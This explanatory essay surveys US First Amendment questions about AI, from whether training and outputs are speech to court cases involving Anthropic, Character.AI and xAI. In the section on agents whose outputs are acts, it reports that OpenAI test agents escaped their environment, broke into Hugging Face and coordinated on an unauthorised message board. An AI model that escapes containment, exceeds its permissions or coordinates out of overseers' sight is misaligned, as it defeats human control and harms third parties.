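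Volokh compares an AI company to a publisher who sets a newspaper's editorial direction. He notes that some developers go to great lengths to keep their models from producing hate speech, while others advertise theirs as "uncensored". These opposite choices are reasonable evidence that developers are exercising judgment, since engineering alone doesn't determine what a model should refuse to say.

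FIRE (2026), a free speech group, argues that Claude's safeguards express the values of the people who built it, so the government cannot make Anthropic remove them, just as it cannot make a newspaper print an article. FIRE made this argument in a June 2026 court brief supporting Anthropic in a dispute with the Pentagon. EFF, the Cato Institute and two other organisations joined the brief.

### What *Moody* left open

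All nine justices agreed to send the Florida and Texas cases back without deciding whether the laws were constitutional, because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the laws covered, as they must when someone asks them to strike down a whole law. The majority also said in a footnote that it wasn't dealing with feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave online and don't apply the platform's own content standards. Such a feed seems closer to a model that has only learned to predict the next word than to one that people have trained to follow written rules.

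Justice Barrett joined the majority but wrote separately about algorithms. She thought the First Amendment protects people's choice to remove posts that take a certain position, even if they use an algorithm to find them. But a platform's owners might "hand the reins to an AI tool" and ask it to remove whatever is hateful. If a language model works out what counts as hateful, she asked, has a human being made an expressive choice at all? Justice Alito, joined by Justices Thomas and Gorsuch, had a similar doubt, because even the people who build AI models often don't understand the models' decisions.

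Bangert concludes that AI-driven decisions too far removed from human ones may not get First Amendment protection. That is a fair prediction, since four justices expressed that doubt, but their separate opinions don't bind lower courts.

Barrett's question is hard to answer for companies that train models on written principles. In Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, the model evaluates and revises its own answers against the company's constitution during training. People wrote that document, which is the kind of human choice Barrett would protect. But the model has to interpret words like "harmful" in a vast number of cases, which is close to her example of a tool that removes "hateful" posts. A company's claim is therefore probably stronger for specific rules. A rule never to endorse a candidate is plainly the company's choice, while an instruction to be kind leaves the model far more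 to decide.

### Critics of the analogy

Some critics of the comparison with editors still want courts to protect platforms. Before the Court ruled in *Moody*, Langvardt and Rozenshtein's *The platforms should win the NetChoice content moderation cases—but narrowly* supported the platforms but not the sweeping terms of the debate. In a later article, they urged lower courts to move beyond what they call the editorial analogy. One of their reasons, according to The Regulatory Review's *A New Approach to Understanding Content Moderation* (2025), is that the only binding part of *Moody* is the order sending the cases back. Reid's *Moody v. Netchoice and Telecom Law's First Amendment* (2026) likewise describes the justices' five opinions as "dicta-laden", meaning full of remarks that weren't needed to decide the case.

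Lower courts often follow such remarks anyway, particularly when a majority of the Supreme Court has made them. The other part of Langvardt and Rozenshtein's proposal may therefore matter more. In a 2025 article in the *Journal of Free Speech Law*, they propose that courts ask how a rule affects communication between users in practice. They were writing about platforms, but a court could apply the same test to AI by looking at what a law on training stops people from saying or learning. It then wouldn't need to decide whether an engineer who adjusts a model resembles an editor.

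Salib challenges the comparison more directly when he argues that developers want a model able to discuss anything. A newspaper that printed every letter it received, regardless of viewpoint, would have no editorial line for the First Amendment to protect. Volokh answers that developers train models to produce some kinds of content and avoid others, and that this is even more true of the specialised models that companies build on general ones.

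Each of them seems right about a different part of a model's behaviour. A company that trains its model to stay neutral on abortion has made a choice about abortion, and a law overriding that choice would interfere with something the company meant. It has made no choice about corn pests, unless a court accepts Paradis's view that selecting the training data counts as one.

### Can the government order a model with different values?

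The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon raised the question in a different form. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended them in public. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued, claiming that the government was retaliating against it for speaking about AI safety.

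In March 2026, Doğa Özden, then a third-year law student at Cornell, published *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make* as a guest post on a law professor's blog. Özden argued that Anthropic had another claim, based on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023). In that case, Lorie Smith wanted to design custom wedding websites, but not for same-sex couples, and she feared that Colorado would prosecute her under its anti-discrimination law. Colorado argued that the websites were a commercial product, but the Supreme Court held that the state couldn't make her create expressive work with a message she disagreed with.

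Özden compares Claude to Smith's websites. Anthropic's constitution is about 30,000 words long, and its main author is Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company. Writing it is obviously speech. Özden argues that training a model on it is expressive too, because people have to judge whether the model refuses too much, how often it should revise its answers and when it has become preachy. In Özden's view, the finished work is the set of weights, which contains the company's values just as a website's code contains its designer's message, so a government that orders a company to train a model with values the company rejects is ordering it to create an expressive work.

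This argument doesn't depend on whether Claude's answers are Anthropic's speech. Özden considers that an advantage over an earlier brief by EFF and others, which focused on outputs. Hegseth had threatened to get Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies' production. If only outputs are protected, the government might make Anthropic retrain the model and hand over the weights. The Pentagon would then run the model itself, and the model's answers would no longer be Anthropic's speech. An argument that training is protected would block the order to retrain.

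*303 Creative* supports this argument less firmly than it seems to. Özden acknowledges that both sides in that case had agreed that the websites were expressive, so the Court never had to say what makes a product expressive. A model also differs from a website. Visitors to Smith's site would read her words and see her artwork, but nobody reads a model's weights, and a model that sorts phone records for an intelligence agency may produce nothing for its user to read about whether surveillance is right. The comparison works better for a model that gives people advice about politics or morals.

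Michael Dorf, the law professor who runs the blog, had doubted a few days earlier that Anthropic's refusal was speech. In Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026), he imagines a company that sells humane animal traps to the National Park Service on condition that rangers use them only to relocate wolves. The service asks to use the traps for any lawful purpose, and the company refuses because it suspects that rangers will kill the wolves to please ranchers. Dorf says that if the government then punishes the company, it is retaliating against conduct. In his view, refusing to take part in something wrong isn't speech, even if the company acts on principle and announces its refusal in a press release.

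Dorf made an exception for a company that the government orders to create custom expression, and he accepted that language models, unlike traps, are "in a sense built out of expression". He left open whether that would be enough for Anthropic to win. He also thought the company could win by showing that officials were punishing it for other things it had said.

### How the courts have ruled on Anthropic

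Anthropic won on that last ground in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In the court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026), Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism. Hegseth had denounced its "sanctimonious rhetoric", and the Pentagon had complained in a memorandum of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin held that Anthropic's statements about its restrictions were protected speech, and she didn't need to decide whether training Claude was protected too.

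Lin found that the restrictions on military use were "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. If so, the company could have given the Pentagon the terms it wanted by changing a contract, without training a new model. This casts doubt on Özden's assumption that Anthropic could satisfy the Pentagon only by rewriting Claude's constitution.

On 25 September, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case about a different procurement law. The majority said the "supply chain risk" label depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (Huamani, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The panel also rejected the company's First Amendment claim. According to PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary sympathetic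 to the Pentagon, the judges reasoned that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing contract terms, not for its advocacy. That would be consistent with the court's April order declining to suspend the exclusion, in which the judges called Anthropic's refusal "the impetus" for Hegseth's decision (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude*, 2026).

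This reasoning is close to Dorf's example of the traps. But the majority described the facts differently from Lin. It said Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude", and that the Pentagon could reasonably fear the company would alter the model's design to stop it from doing work the Pentagon wanted. On that description, the values Anthropic trains into Claude were part of the reason for the exclusion, which is closer to the situation Özden had in mind.

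The Washington case isn't over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

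### Rules about values and rules about capability or scale

Even if a court accepted that training expresses a company's values, the company might still lose its challenges to some laws that affect training. Özden imagines a "Patriotic AI Act" that requires every model in the United States to support the current administration's policies, express confidence in the president and discourage users from reading criticism of the government. A company that trains its model to discuss politics even-handedly would have to replace its own values with the government's. *303 Creative* and the majority opinion in *Moody* would both help the company, because the law dictates a message to change the balance of opinion.

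Özden says that without protection for training, the government could turn models into tools for propaganda. That seems too pessimistic, because Sunstein and Volokh would object to a law that did this on behalf of the people who use the models, whether or not training is anyone's speech. Protection for training would mainly give the developer a claim of its own.

Suppose instead that Congress caps the computing power anyone may use to train a model. A company that wants to build a patriotic model and one that wants to build a pacifist model face the same cap, and each can still train a smaller model on exactly the document it wrote. Congress hasn't told either company what values to give its model, so neither can use the argument that defeats the Patriotic AI Act.

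The Supreme Court's TikTok decision of January 2025 supports treating the two laws differently. Congress had required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. TikTok argued that its algorithm was protected speech because it showed users the company's preferred mix of videos. The justices unanimously upheld the law. Bangert explains that the law, unlike the Florida and Texas laws in *Moody*, didn't target editorial activity, and that the government had a reason unrelated to speech, which was to keep China from collecting data on 170 million Americans. A law can therefore drastically affect a company's editorial choices and still survive. But the decision depended heavily on foreign control, so it only partly supports a limit on American developers.

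Özden expects limits on computing power to get only rational basis review. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. If training is expression, a limit on training restricts how much expression a company can produce, and courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to content-neutral laws that do this. A company might add that a small model can't apply its values with enough subtlety. Paradis would go further and apply strict scrutiny. The company would have an argument, but it would have to show that the limit burdens its expression too much, not just that the limit affects it.

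Rules about what a model can do are harder to classify, and much depends on their wording. In another of Özden's examples, a company called Murderbot sells robot bodyguards trained on the principle that deadly force may be justified to save the user's life, and the robots start killing innocent people. Özden thinks a law against knowingly training a civilian AI to kill people would face strict scrutiny, because it forbids teaching a model a particular value. A law that only bars civilian robots from killing people would avoid strict scrutiny, because the company could keep its principles and comply by adding a filter or a physical safety mechanism.

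The first version may be safer than Özden thinks. A state can surely forbid people to train dogs to attack strangers, even if a trainer sincerely believes in self-defence and writes a book about it. The trainer is still free to hold and publish that belief, and the state is regulating what the dog does.

Values are harder to separate from capabilities when the dangerous thing a model does is answer questions. Suppose a law forbids the release of any model that will explain how to make a virus more contagious. A developer whose model already refuses such requests has no editorial complaint, but one that believes all scientific knowledge should be open, and has trained its model to answer, could say that the law overrides its editorial choice. FIRE's comparison with a newspaper would support that developer too, because the right to decide what a model refuses presumably includes the right to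 have it refuse nothing.

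## If outputs are speech, can dangerous instructions and actions still be regulated?

If courts accept the broad-protection position, a developer whose model explains how to make a virus more contagious would have a First Amendment claim, and so would the people who want to read the explanation. The government could still argue that the explanation belongs to a category of speech that the First Amendment doesn't protect. It could also concede that the speech is protected and argue that its law passes a demanding test anyway. The law in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), a case about advice to terrorist groups, passed such a test. Or the government could regulate what AI systems do when they control computers and equipment, instead of their answers.

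### Incitement

Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, told a rally in Ohio that there might have to be some "revengeance" if the government kept suppressing white people. Ohio convicted him of advocating violence. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1969, ruling that speech counts as incitement only if it is aimed at causing imminent crime and is likely to cause it.

A chatbot's answer could come close to incitement. If a user writes that he is outside his former boss's house with a gun, and the chatbot urges him to go in, the violence is imminent and perhaps likely. But someone who asks how to alter a virus would probably need months in a laboratory before he could hurt anyone, and the answer can describe every step without urging him to act. Incitement therefore covers very few of the answers that worry safety regulators.

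### Instructions for committing a crime

A more promising category is speech integral to criminal conduct. It comes from *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949), in which a union picketed an ice company to make it stop selling to non-union drivers. The company would have broken Missouri's antitrust law by agreeing, and the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment didn't protect picketing for that purpose.

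Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, rely on Volokh's survey of cases for the limits of the exception for speech integral to criminal conduct. The speech has to help cause or threaten some other crime, and a legislature can't meet this requirement by making the speech itself a crime. So Congress couldn't ban explanations of how to alter a virus and then justify the ban by arguing that each explanation is integral to the crime of explaining. It would have to connect the explanation to someone making or using a weapon.

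The best-known case about criminal instructions, *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997), arose from three murders in Maryland in March 1993. James Perry killed Mildred Horn, her eight-year-old son Trevor and Trevor's nurse, Janice Saunders. Mildred's former husband wanted the $2 million settlement Trevor had received for injuries that left him paralysed, so he hired Perry. Perry had a copy of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, in his apartment. Judge Luttig's opinion matches Perry's actions to the book's advice. For example, Perry got expenses in advance, took a room at a nearby motel, and stole a watch and some bank cards to make the murders look like a burglary.

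The victims' relatives sued the publisher, Paladin, for aiding and abetting the murders. The trial court ruled for Paladin, but the Fourth Circuit held that the First Amendment didn't bar the suit. According to the Free Speech Center's *Hit Man Manual*, the Fourth Circuit thought the trial court had misread *Brandenburg*, because that case protects teaching in the abstract that violence is justified, but not preparing others to commit it.

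Paladin's intent was central to this result. The company had agreed, for the purposes of the lawsuit, that it intended to help murderers. The court said that evidence of such intent, apart from the words of the book, would exist only in "the rarest case." Henderson and colleagues add that critics have attacked the court's reasoning, and that most courts have refused to hold publishers liable in less extreme cases.

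The mushroom encyclopedia case, *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (Sneed, 1991), went the other way. Two people picked and ate mushrooms that the book had led them to think were safe, and both needed liver transplants. They argued that the book was a defective product and that the publisher should have checked it. The Ninth Circuit rejected both claims, holding that product liability law deals with tangible things and that a publisher has no duty to readers to investigate a book's accuracy. In *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, an article for FIRE, Tone (2026) illustrates the first point with a book whose binding explodes when opened. A reader hurt by the binding could sue over a defective product, but a reader hurt by acting on the book's ideas could not.

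A chatbot that explains how to make a pathogen resembles *Hit Man* in that the information is accurate and the people who die are strangers, but it resembles the encyclopedia in that the company didn't want anyone to get hurt. Courts have no settled rule for this combination. Volokh thinks the answer could depend on what state of mind a court requires. He thinks ordinary publishers probably wouldn't be liable for negligently distributing information that helps criminals but might be liable for doing so knowingly, and he would treat AI companies the same way. If a law requires purpose, a company is liable only if the employees responsible for the software were deliberately trying to promote crime. A lawsuit claiming that ChatGPT aided a mass shooting at a university could test some of this, but it was still at an early stage when Navaroli (2026) wrote *Does AI Have Speech Rights?* in July.

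### Whose intent counts?

These rules were made for human speakers, whose intentions a jury can infer from what they said and did. When a model writes the instructions, usually nobody at the company chose or saw the words, and courts don't recognise the model as having a state of mind.

Henderson and colleagues imagine a user who asks a model for a hit man's manual, follows it and kills someone. A human author might be liable under *Rice*. But they write that "AI doesn't 'intend' anything", and they think proving that the developer had the necessary intent would be nearly impossible. Two Supreme Court decisions from 2023 add to the difficulty. In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued social media companies, which knew in general that the group used their services. The Court held that this wasn't enough to make the companies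 liable for aiding the attack. In *United States v. Hansen*, the Court upheld a law against encouraging illegal immigration only by reading it narrowly, to cover people who purposely solicit or facilitate specific illegal acts.

Henderson and colleagues infer that a company probably wouldn't be liable for aiding a crime even if it knew in general terms that its model was giving dangerous advice. They see a stronger case against someone who fine-tunes a model specifically to help criminals. They think a company might also be liable if it told its staff to make the model as helpful as possible and the staff knowingly trained it to help with crimes, but they expect this to be rare.

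They also worry that this could discourage companies from examining their models' answers. A company that looks may learn things that make it liable, so its lawyers might prefer that it didn't, while a safety regulator would want it to. For defamation, these scholars would stop asking about state of mind when the speaker is an AI, and would hold a company liable only if it hadn't followed standard practices for preventing false statements. They are more tentative about other harms, but they mention that regulators could certify a system's safeguards in advance. Lemley and Henderson also wrote with Volokh in favour of protecting AI outputs, so at least two defenders of that protection are open to rules of this kind.

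Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose a more general solution, in which courts would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Where a human speaker would be liable only for acting knowingly or purposely, they would require the people who design and use the program to take reasonable care. They think a company shouldn't get a lighter duty by replacing a human agent with a program. Their detailed examples are defamation and copyright. Under the same approach, a jury in a case about a pathogen would consider whether a reasonable developer would have tested the model and filtered its answers, and nobody would need to prove that the developer wanted an epidemic.

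The main constitutional obstacle is *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), about a man who sent threatening messages online. The Supreme Court held that the state had to prove he had some awareness that his messages were threatening, and that recklessness was enough. Without that requirement, Justice Kagan explained, people unsure where the legal line is would censor themselves. Ayres and Balkin reply that a program can't be frightened into silence. The company that runs the program can still be frightened into restricting what it says, and Tone argues that this effect may be even stronger for an AI company than for a newspaper, because the AI company can't review every sentence and may have to block whole subjects.

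Ayres and Balkin also consider the rights of listeners. They point out that a malicious libel gets no extra protection just because readers want to see it. That is a good answer to anyone who claims a right to read the harmful output itself, but it doesn't really address the harmless chemistry answers that a nervous company would block at the same time. How much this overblocking matters probably depends on the law. Requiring companies to block detailed protocols for enhancing viruses would take very little away from most users, but a company liable for every harmful answer might block all discussion of medicine.

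Margot Kaminski, a law professor who reviewed two articles on AI liability for Jotwell in 2024, isn't sure that courts would accept product liability as a way around the intent requirement after *Counterman*, but she thinks the Court's reasoning leaves room for it.

One of those articles, by Jane Bambauer, starts at an earlier point in a lawsuit, when the court decides whether the company owed the injured person any duty of care. If it didn't, the case ends before the court considers whether the company was careless. According to Jotwell, Bambauer thinks a court might find little or no duty if an AI system resembles a book or a stranger, but a demanding one if it acts as a medical adviser. The court could also compare models to "wandering precocious children", whose parents can be liable for failing to supervise them. It would then look at what the developer had done to find and fix recurring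 problems.

In her introduction, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Journal of Free Speech Law* (2023), Bambauer warns that the existing rules on duty could be too broad, too narrow, or both. According to the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications' *Negligent AI Speech*, she would have courts start by presuming that AI output is like Google search results or the mass media. Most lawsuits over general information would then fail early. A court might make an exception for a company that repeatedly found the same dangerous answer and did nothing, but her presumption favours developers.

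Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, are less willing to assume that AI systems lack anything like intentions. They cite experiments in which agents persisted in their goals and formed their own strategies. They propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, without making the AI a legal person. These factors could help with statutes that require intent, but it is less clear that they would satisfy the First Amendment, since the Court in *Counterman* required proof of what a human defendant actually understood.

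A legislature could avoid part of the problem by requiring tests before release. If evaluators show a company that its model gives working instructions for a pathogen, and the company releases the model anyway, it can't claim it didn't know. It would still lack the purpose of helping terrorists, so the result would depend on whether knowledge alone is enough, which Volokh regards as unresolved.

### When an output is an act

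All of this concerns answers that a person reads and then uses. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues discuss AI agents, which they define as systems that can do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. They warn that such agents will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal if a person did them.

An agent typically works in a loop. The model writes a line of text, such as a command to copy a file or pay an invoice. Other software carries out the command and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next line. The output is still text, but it makes something happen without anyone reading it. The functional position is strongest here. A thief who empties a bank account by typing instructions has no free speech defence, and it is hard to see why he should have one if his software types them instead. *Corley* also gives the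 government some support, because the court treated code as speech but applied only intermediate scrutiny to a law aimed at what a program did.

In a real example from July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills with reduced safeguards when the agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI (August 2026) concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that its agents had probably carried out the attack. METR (August 2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board.

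Tone treats the break-in as action, which ordinary tort law can address. This is a significant concession because FIRE usually argues for strong protection of AI outputs. Volokh made a similar concession about self-driving cars on the Hoover Institution podcast. The agents' messages to one another look more like speech than their commands do, but the listener argument would do little to protect those messages because no person was waiting to read them.

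Other agents are harder to classify. An agent that emails people to trick them into revealing their passwords is committing fraud, which the First Amendment doesn't protect even when a human does it. An agent that posts campaign messages also runs commands, but each command publishes political speech, so a state that banned the posts couldn't escape First Amendment review by saying it was only regulating the click that sent them. The classification depends on whether the state is trying to prevent the effect of the command itself or the effect of the message on its readers.

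### When the same model talks and acts

Tone observes that the line between speech and action may run "through the middle of a single system", because one model can both answer questions and act as an agent. A law can sometimes follow that line. For example, Congress could forbid companies from letting agents move money or enter other people's networks without certain safeguards, while leaving people free to ask the same model about history.

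A law that removes the model burdens both uses. Its challengers would argue that it restricts substantially more speech than necessary, because the government could have disconnected the model from bank accounts and networks instead. The government has a decent reply if the company wants to publish the weights, because anyone who downloads them can connect the model to whatever they like. The government might also reply that a model with no tools can still tell a person which commands to type. But this would weaken its position, because the case would again be about instructions, with the danger coming from what a reader learns.

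Salib would have less trouble here, because he gives outputs less protection. If courts reject his view, a government that wants to restrict a whole model would do better to rely on evidence of what the model does by itself, such as a break-in by agents. A transcript in which a model explains how to break in would be much less useful, even if the explanation would work.

### Liability after harm and rules before it

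A legislature can make a company pay after its model causes an injury, or it can impose requirements on the company before anyone gets hurt. Courts have traditionally been more suspicious of restricting speech in advance than of penalizing it afterward, and several defenders of AI speech share that suspicion.

Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, accepts defamation suits and punishment for incitement and true threats. He expects courts to strike down most laws on what chatbots may say, including restrictions on messages about self-harm. He also objects to suits that blame a chatbot's design for a death when the injury came from its words. But he thinks privacy requirements and disclosure mandates are more likely to face only intermediate scrutiny, and that well-designed ones have a reasonable chance of surviving. The James Madison Institute (2025), a think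 tank, similarly accepts that existing tort law still matters, especially defamation, and urges caution about content mandates and about liability so heavy that it works as a prior restraint.

Tone is wary even of liability after the fact. He cites *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), in which the Supreme Court held that a damages award for speech is an exercise of state power and has to satisfy the First Amendment. The end of the *Hit Man* case gives him some support, because the threat of damages took the book off the market about as effectively as a ban on selling it would have. No jury decided whether Paladin was liable. Its insurer wouldn't risk a trial, and Paladin withdrew the book from its catalogue, as the IBPA's *First Amendment Takes a Hit in Paladin Press Case* reports.

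Ketan Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote *Law-Following AI*, has the opposite worry. In an article for the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, he argues that liability after harm isn't enough for the most advanced AI, and that it can backfire by discouraging developers from investigating and disclosing risks that only they can find. He also wants strong regulation in advance. His argument is especially persuasive for an epidemic, whose damage no company could pay for afterwards.

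The First Amendment makes it harder to require official approval for a model's answers than for its actions. A developer that needs approval before its model may discuss virology can argue that the requirement is a prior restraint, and would have a good chance of persuading a court that had accepted the broad-protection position. Requiring approval before a model may run the controls of a power station is much like requiring a licence to operate any other dangerous equipment.

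## What have courts said about AI and speech so far?

In the best-known American ruling on AI outputs and free speech, the judge declined to decide whether the outputs were speech. Elon Musk's company xAI has since sued over a Colorado discrimination law and a Minnesota ban on tools for making fake nude images. In all three disputes, judges have mostly decided preliminary questions, such as whether a lawsuit may continue or whether a state may enforce its law in the meantime. They have therefore written much less about the First Amendment than the parties have in their briefs.

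### A lawsuit over a teenager's death

In April 2023 Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, began using Character A.I., an app for chatting with invented characters. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted to it and felt he had fallen in love with a character from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024. Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the app, its two founders, and Google, where the founders had previously built a similar model. She claimed, among other things, that the app was a defective product and that the defendants had been negligent.

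In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the defendants asked the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case. They argued that the First Amendment barred all of the plaintiff's claims because users have a right to receive what the AI characters write. On a motion like this, a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead on 21 May 2025.

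Conway began by holding that Character Technologies could rely on its users' rights, although people usually can't go to court to enforce someone else's. The Supreme Court once let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of the young men it couldn't sell to, and she thought Character Technologies was in much the same position because Garcia wanted to restrict what it could offer its users. This was a real gain for AI companies, which can make the listener argument only if courts let them rely on their users' rights.

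But the company also had to show that its users' rights were at stake, and Conway thought this depended on whether the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants compared the chatbot to characters in video games and to people on social media. She replied that they hadn't explained the resemblance, or "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". She concluded that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage.

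Conway left open whether AI output is protected speech, and she could have ruled for the company later in the case. Some people have nevertheless described the decision as holding that AI output is unprotected. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, lists among the decision's takeaways that the outputs "are not protected speech".

Garcia had argued that speech requires a human who intends to express something. Conway agreed with the defendants that this requirement comes from the test for expressive conduct, not from cases about words. But she inferred that words must also be expressive to count as speech, and she looked to Justice Barrett's concurrence in *Moody*. Barrett had asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform lets a language model decide which posts are hateful. To Conway, the chatbot's output seemed closer to that example than to an algorithm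 that carries out a choice people have already made.

According to the National Constitution Center, Garcia's lawyers called the 1983 talking cat case a large obstacle for the company, which was trying to attribute speech to something that isn't a person. Conway cited the case only in a footnote, to support the point that a chatbot has no constitutional rights of its own.

### Should the judge have decided the question?

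Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls the idea that there was no speech "clearly, categorically, unambiguously wrong". He thinks strings of words are speech by definition, so a court can ask who the speaker is but not whether there is any speech. He also objects that a concurrence isn't law. He puts some of the blame on the defendants' arguments, at least as Conway described them. By relying on their users' right to listen instead of their own right to publish, they gave up some of their best arguments and had to defend the right of a listener who was allegedly addicted to what he was receiving.

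AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) criticises the use of Barrett's concurrence because she was discussing a platform's editorial choices, whereas the defence in *Garcia* rested on users' right to receive speech. This is a strong objection, because a reader can want a text even if no human chose its words, which is the basis Volokh and colleagues give for the right to hear. Conway assumed, without arguing for it, that listeners have no claim unless the output is speech. Atkinson and colleagues also believe this.

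The best defence of her order is that she ruled very early in the case. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, had urged her in a brief not to dismiss such a novel case before anyone had gathered evidence. Some evidence could have mattered. For example, users of the app can create characters by writing a name and a description, and a judge can't tell from a complaint how much of a character's conversation comes from the user who created it. But such facts mainly help to identify a speaker. Whether listeners have rights when there is no speaker is a question of law, which Conway could have answered without waiting for evidence.

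### The app as a product

Conway also held that the app was a product for the purposes of Garcia's claims, so far as those claims arose from defects in the app and not from "ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia had complained about both. The defects she alleged were the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to report problems, and the human mannerisms that the company gave its characters. She also objected to the content of the chats, namely the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide.

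This distinction is like Tone's distinction between a book with an exploding binding and a book with harmful ideas. It works well for age checks, since you can tell whether an app asks for the user's age without reading a conversation. It works less well for the mannerisms, which included stuttering and sounds like "Uhm". These are design choices, but users experience them as part of what the character says. Goldman thinks the distinction fails entirely, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does, and because designing an app is itself expressive.

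Goldman also argued that an app can't be defective for lacking age checks, because the First Amendment prohibited the government from requiring them online, at least "until we hear otherwise". The month after Conway's order, the Supreme Court upheld an age-check requirement for sexual websites in *Paxton*. The ruling weakens his argument, though a general-use chatbot app is a different kind of service.

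Conway found that, for now, the negligence claim needed only the allegation that the defendants had released an app that created a foreseeable risk they could control. Bambauer's presumption would have weighed against that finding. Conway also let Garcia pursue Google as a component maker, based on Garcia's allegation that it had contributed technology to the model. Goldman worries that this could make any developer liable when another business builds something harmful on its model.

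A company can't automatically appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. FIRE supported an early appeal in its June 2025 *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal*, arguing that Conway had been wrong to rely on Barrett. The parties later settled, and no appeals court decided whether the chatbot's output was speech.

### Is developing a model an expressive act?

On 9 April 2026, xAI asked a federal court in Colorado to block a state law on AI discrimination before it took effect. The law, passed in 2024, required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to assess and disclose risks and to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in important decisions, such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. The company's claims in *X.AI v. Weiser* go well beyond the listener argument in *Garcia*. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026)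 reports that xAI called developing a model an "expressive act".

Cahill (2026) summarises the complaint in *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*. xAI claimed that Colorado would force it to change Grok's training, instructions and outputs to fit the state's views on contested subjects. It also objected to having to publish statements about how it reduces bias, and said that the law burdened its users' right to receive information. Like Özden, who had proposed a similar argument for Anthropic a month earlier, xAI relied on *Moody* and *303 Creative*. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, xAI said that complying would mean "redesigning, retraining, or constraining the Grok model", for example by giving different weight to some of the training data.

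The claim is more plausible for some uses of Grok than for others. If a person asks Grok whether affirmative action is fair, a state that dictates the answer is dictating a message. But when a bank uses the same model to rank loan applications, the output is a score that decides who gets a loan, and laws against lending discrimination have long governed such decisions. Colorado's law mainly addressed the second kind of use. xAI could reply that both uses depend on one set of weights, so retraining the model for banks also changes what it tells everyone else. That reply would be weaker if xAI could comply by adding safeguards only to the version it sells to banks.

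The Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side on 24 April. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* says the department's complaint rests on the Equal Protection Clause, which limits governments' power to treat people differently by race or sex. The department argued that developers would have to discriminate to avoid unequal results. Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026) says the department also objected to the disclosure rules as compelled speech.

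Three days later, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung ordered Colorado not to enforce the law. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, had jointly asked for the order. The legislature was likely to replace the law, and nobody wanted to litigate it in the meantime. The National Law Review's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) explains that Weiser had answered the suit by promising to delay enforcement. Chung didn't rule on whether developing a model is expressive, although Mondaq's headline that a federal court had "blocked" enforcement makes the order sound like a victory for xAI's arguments.

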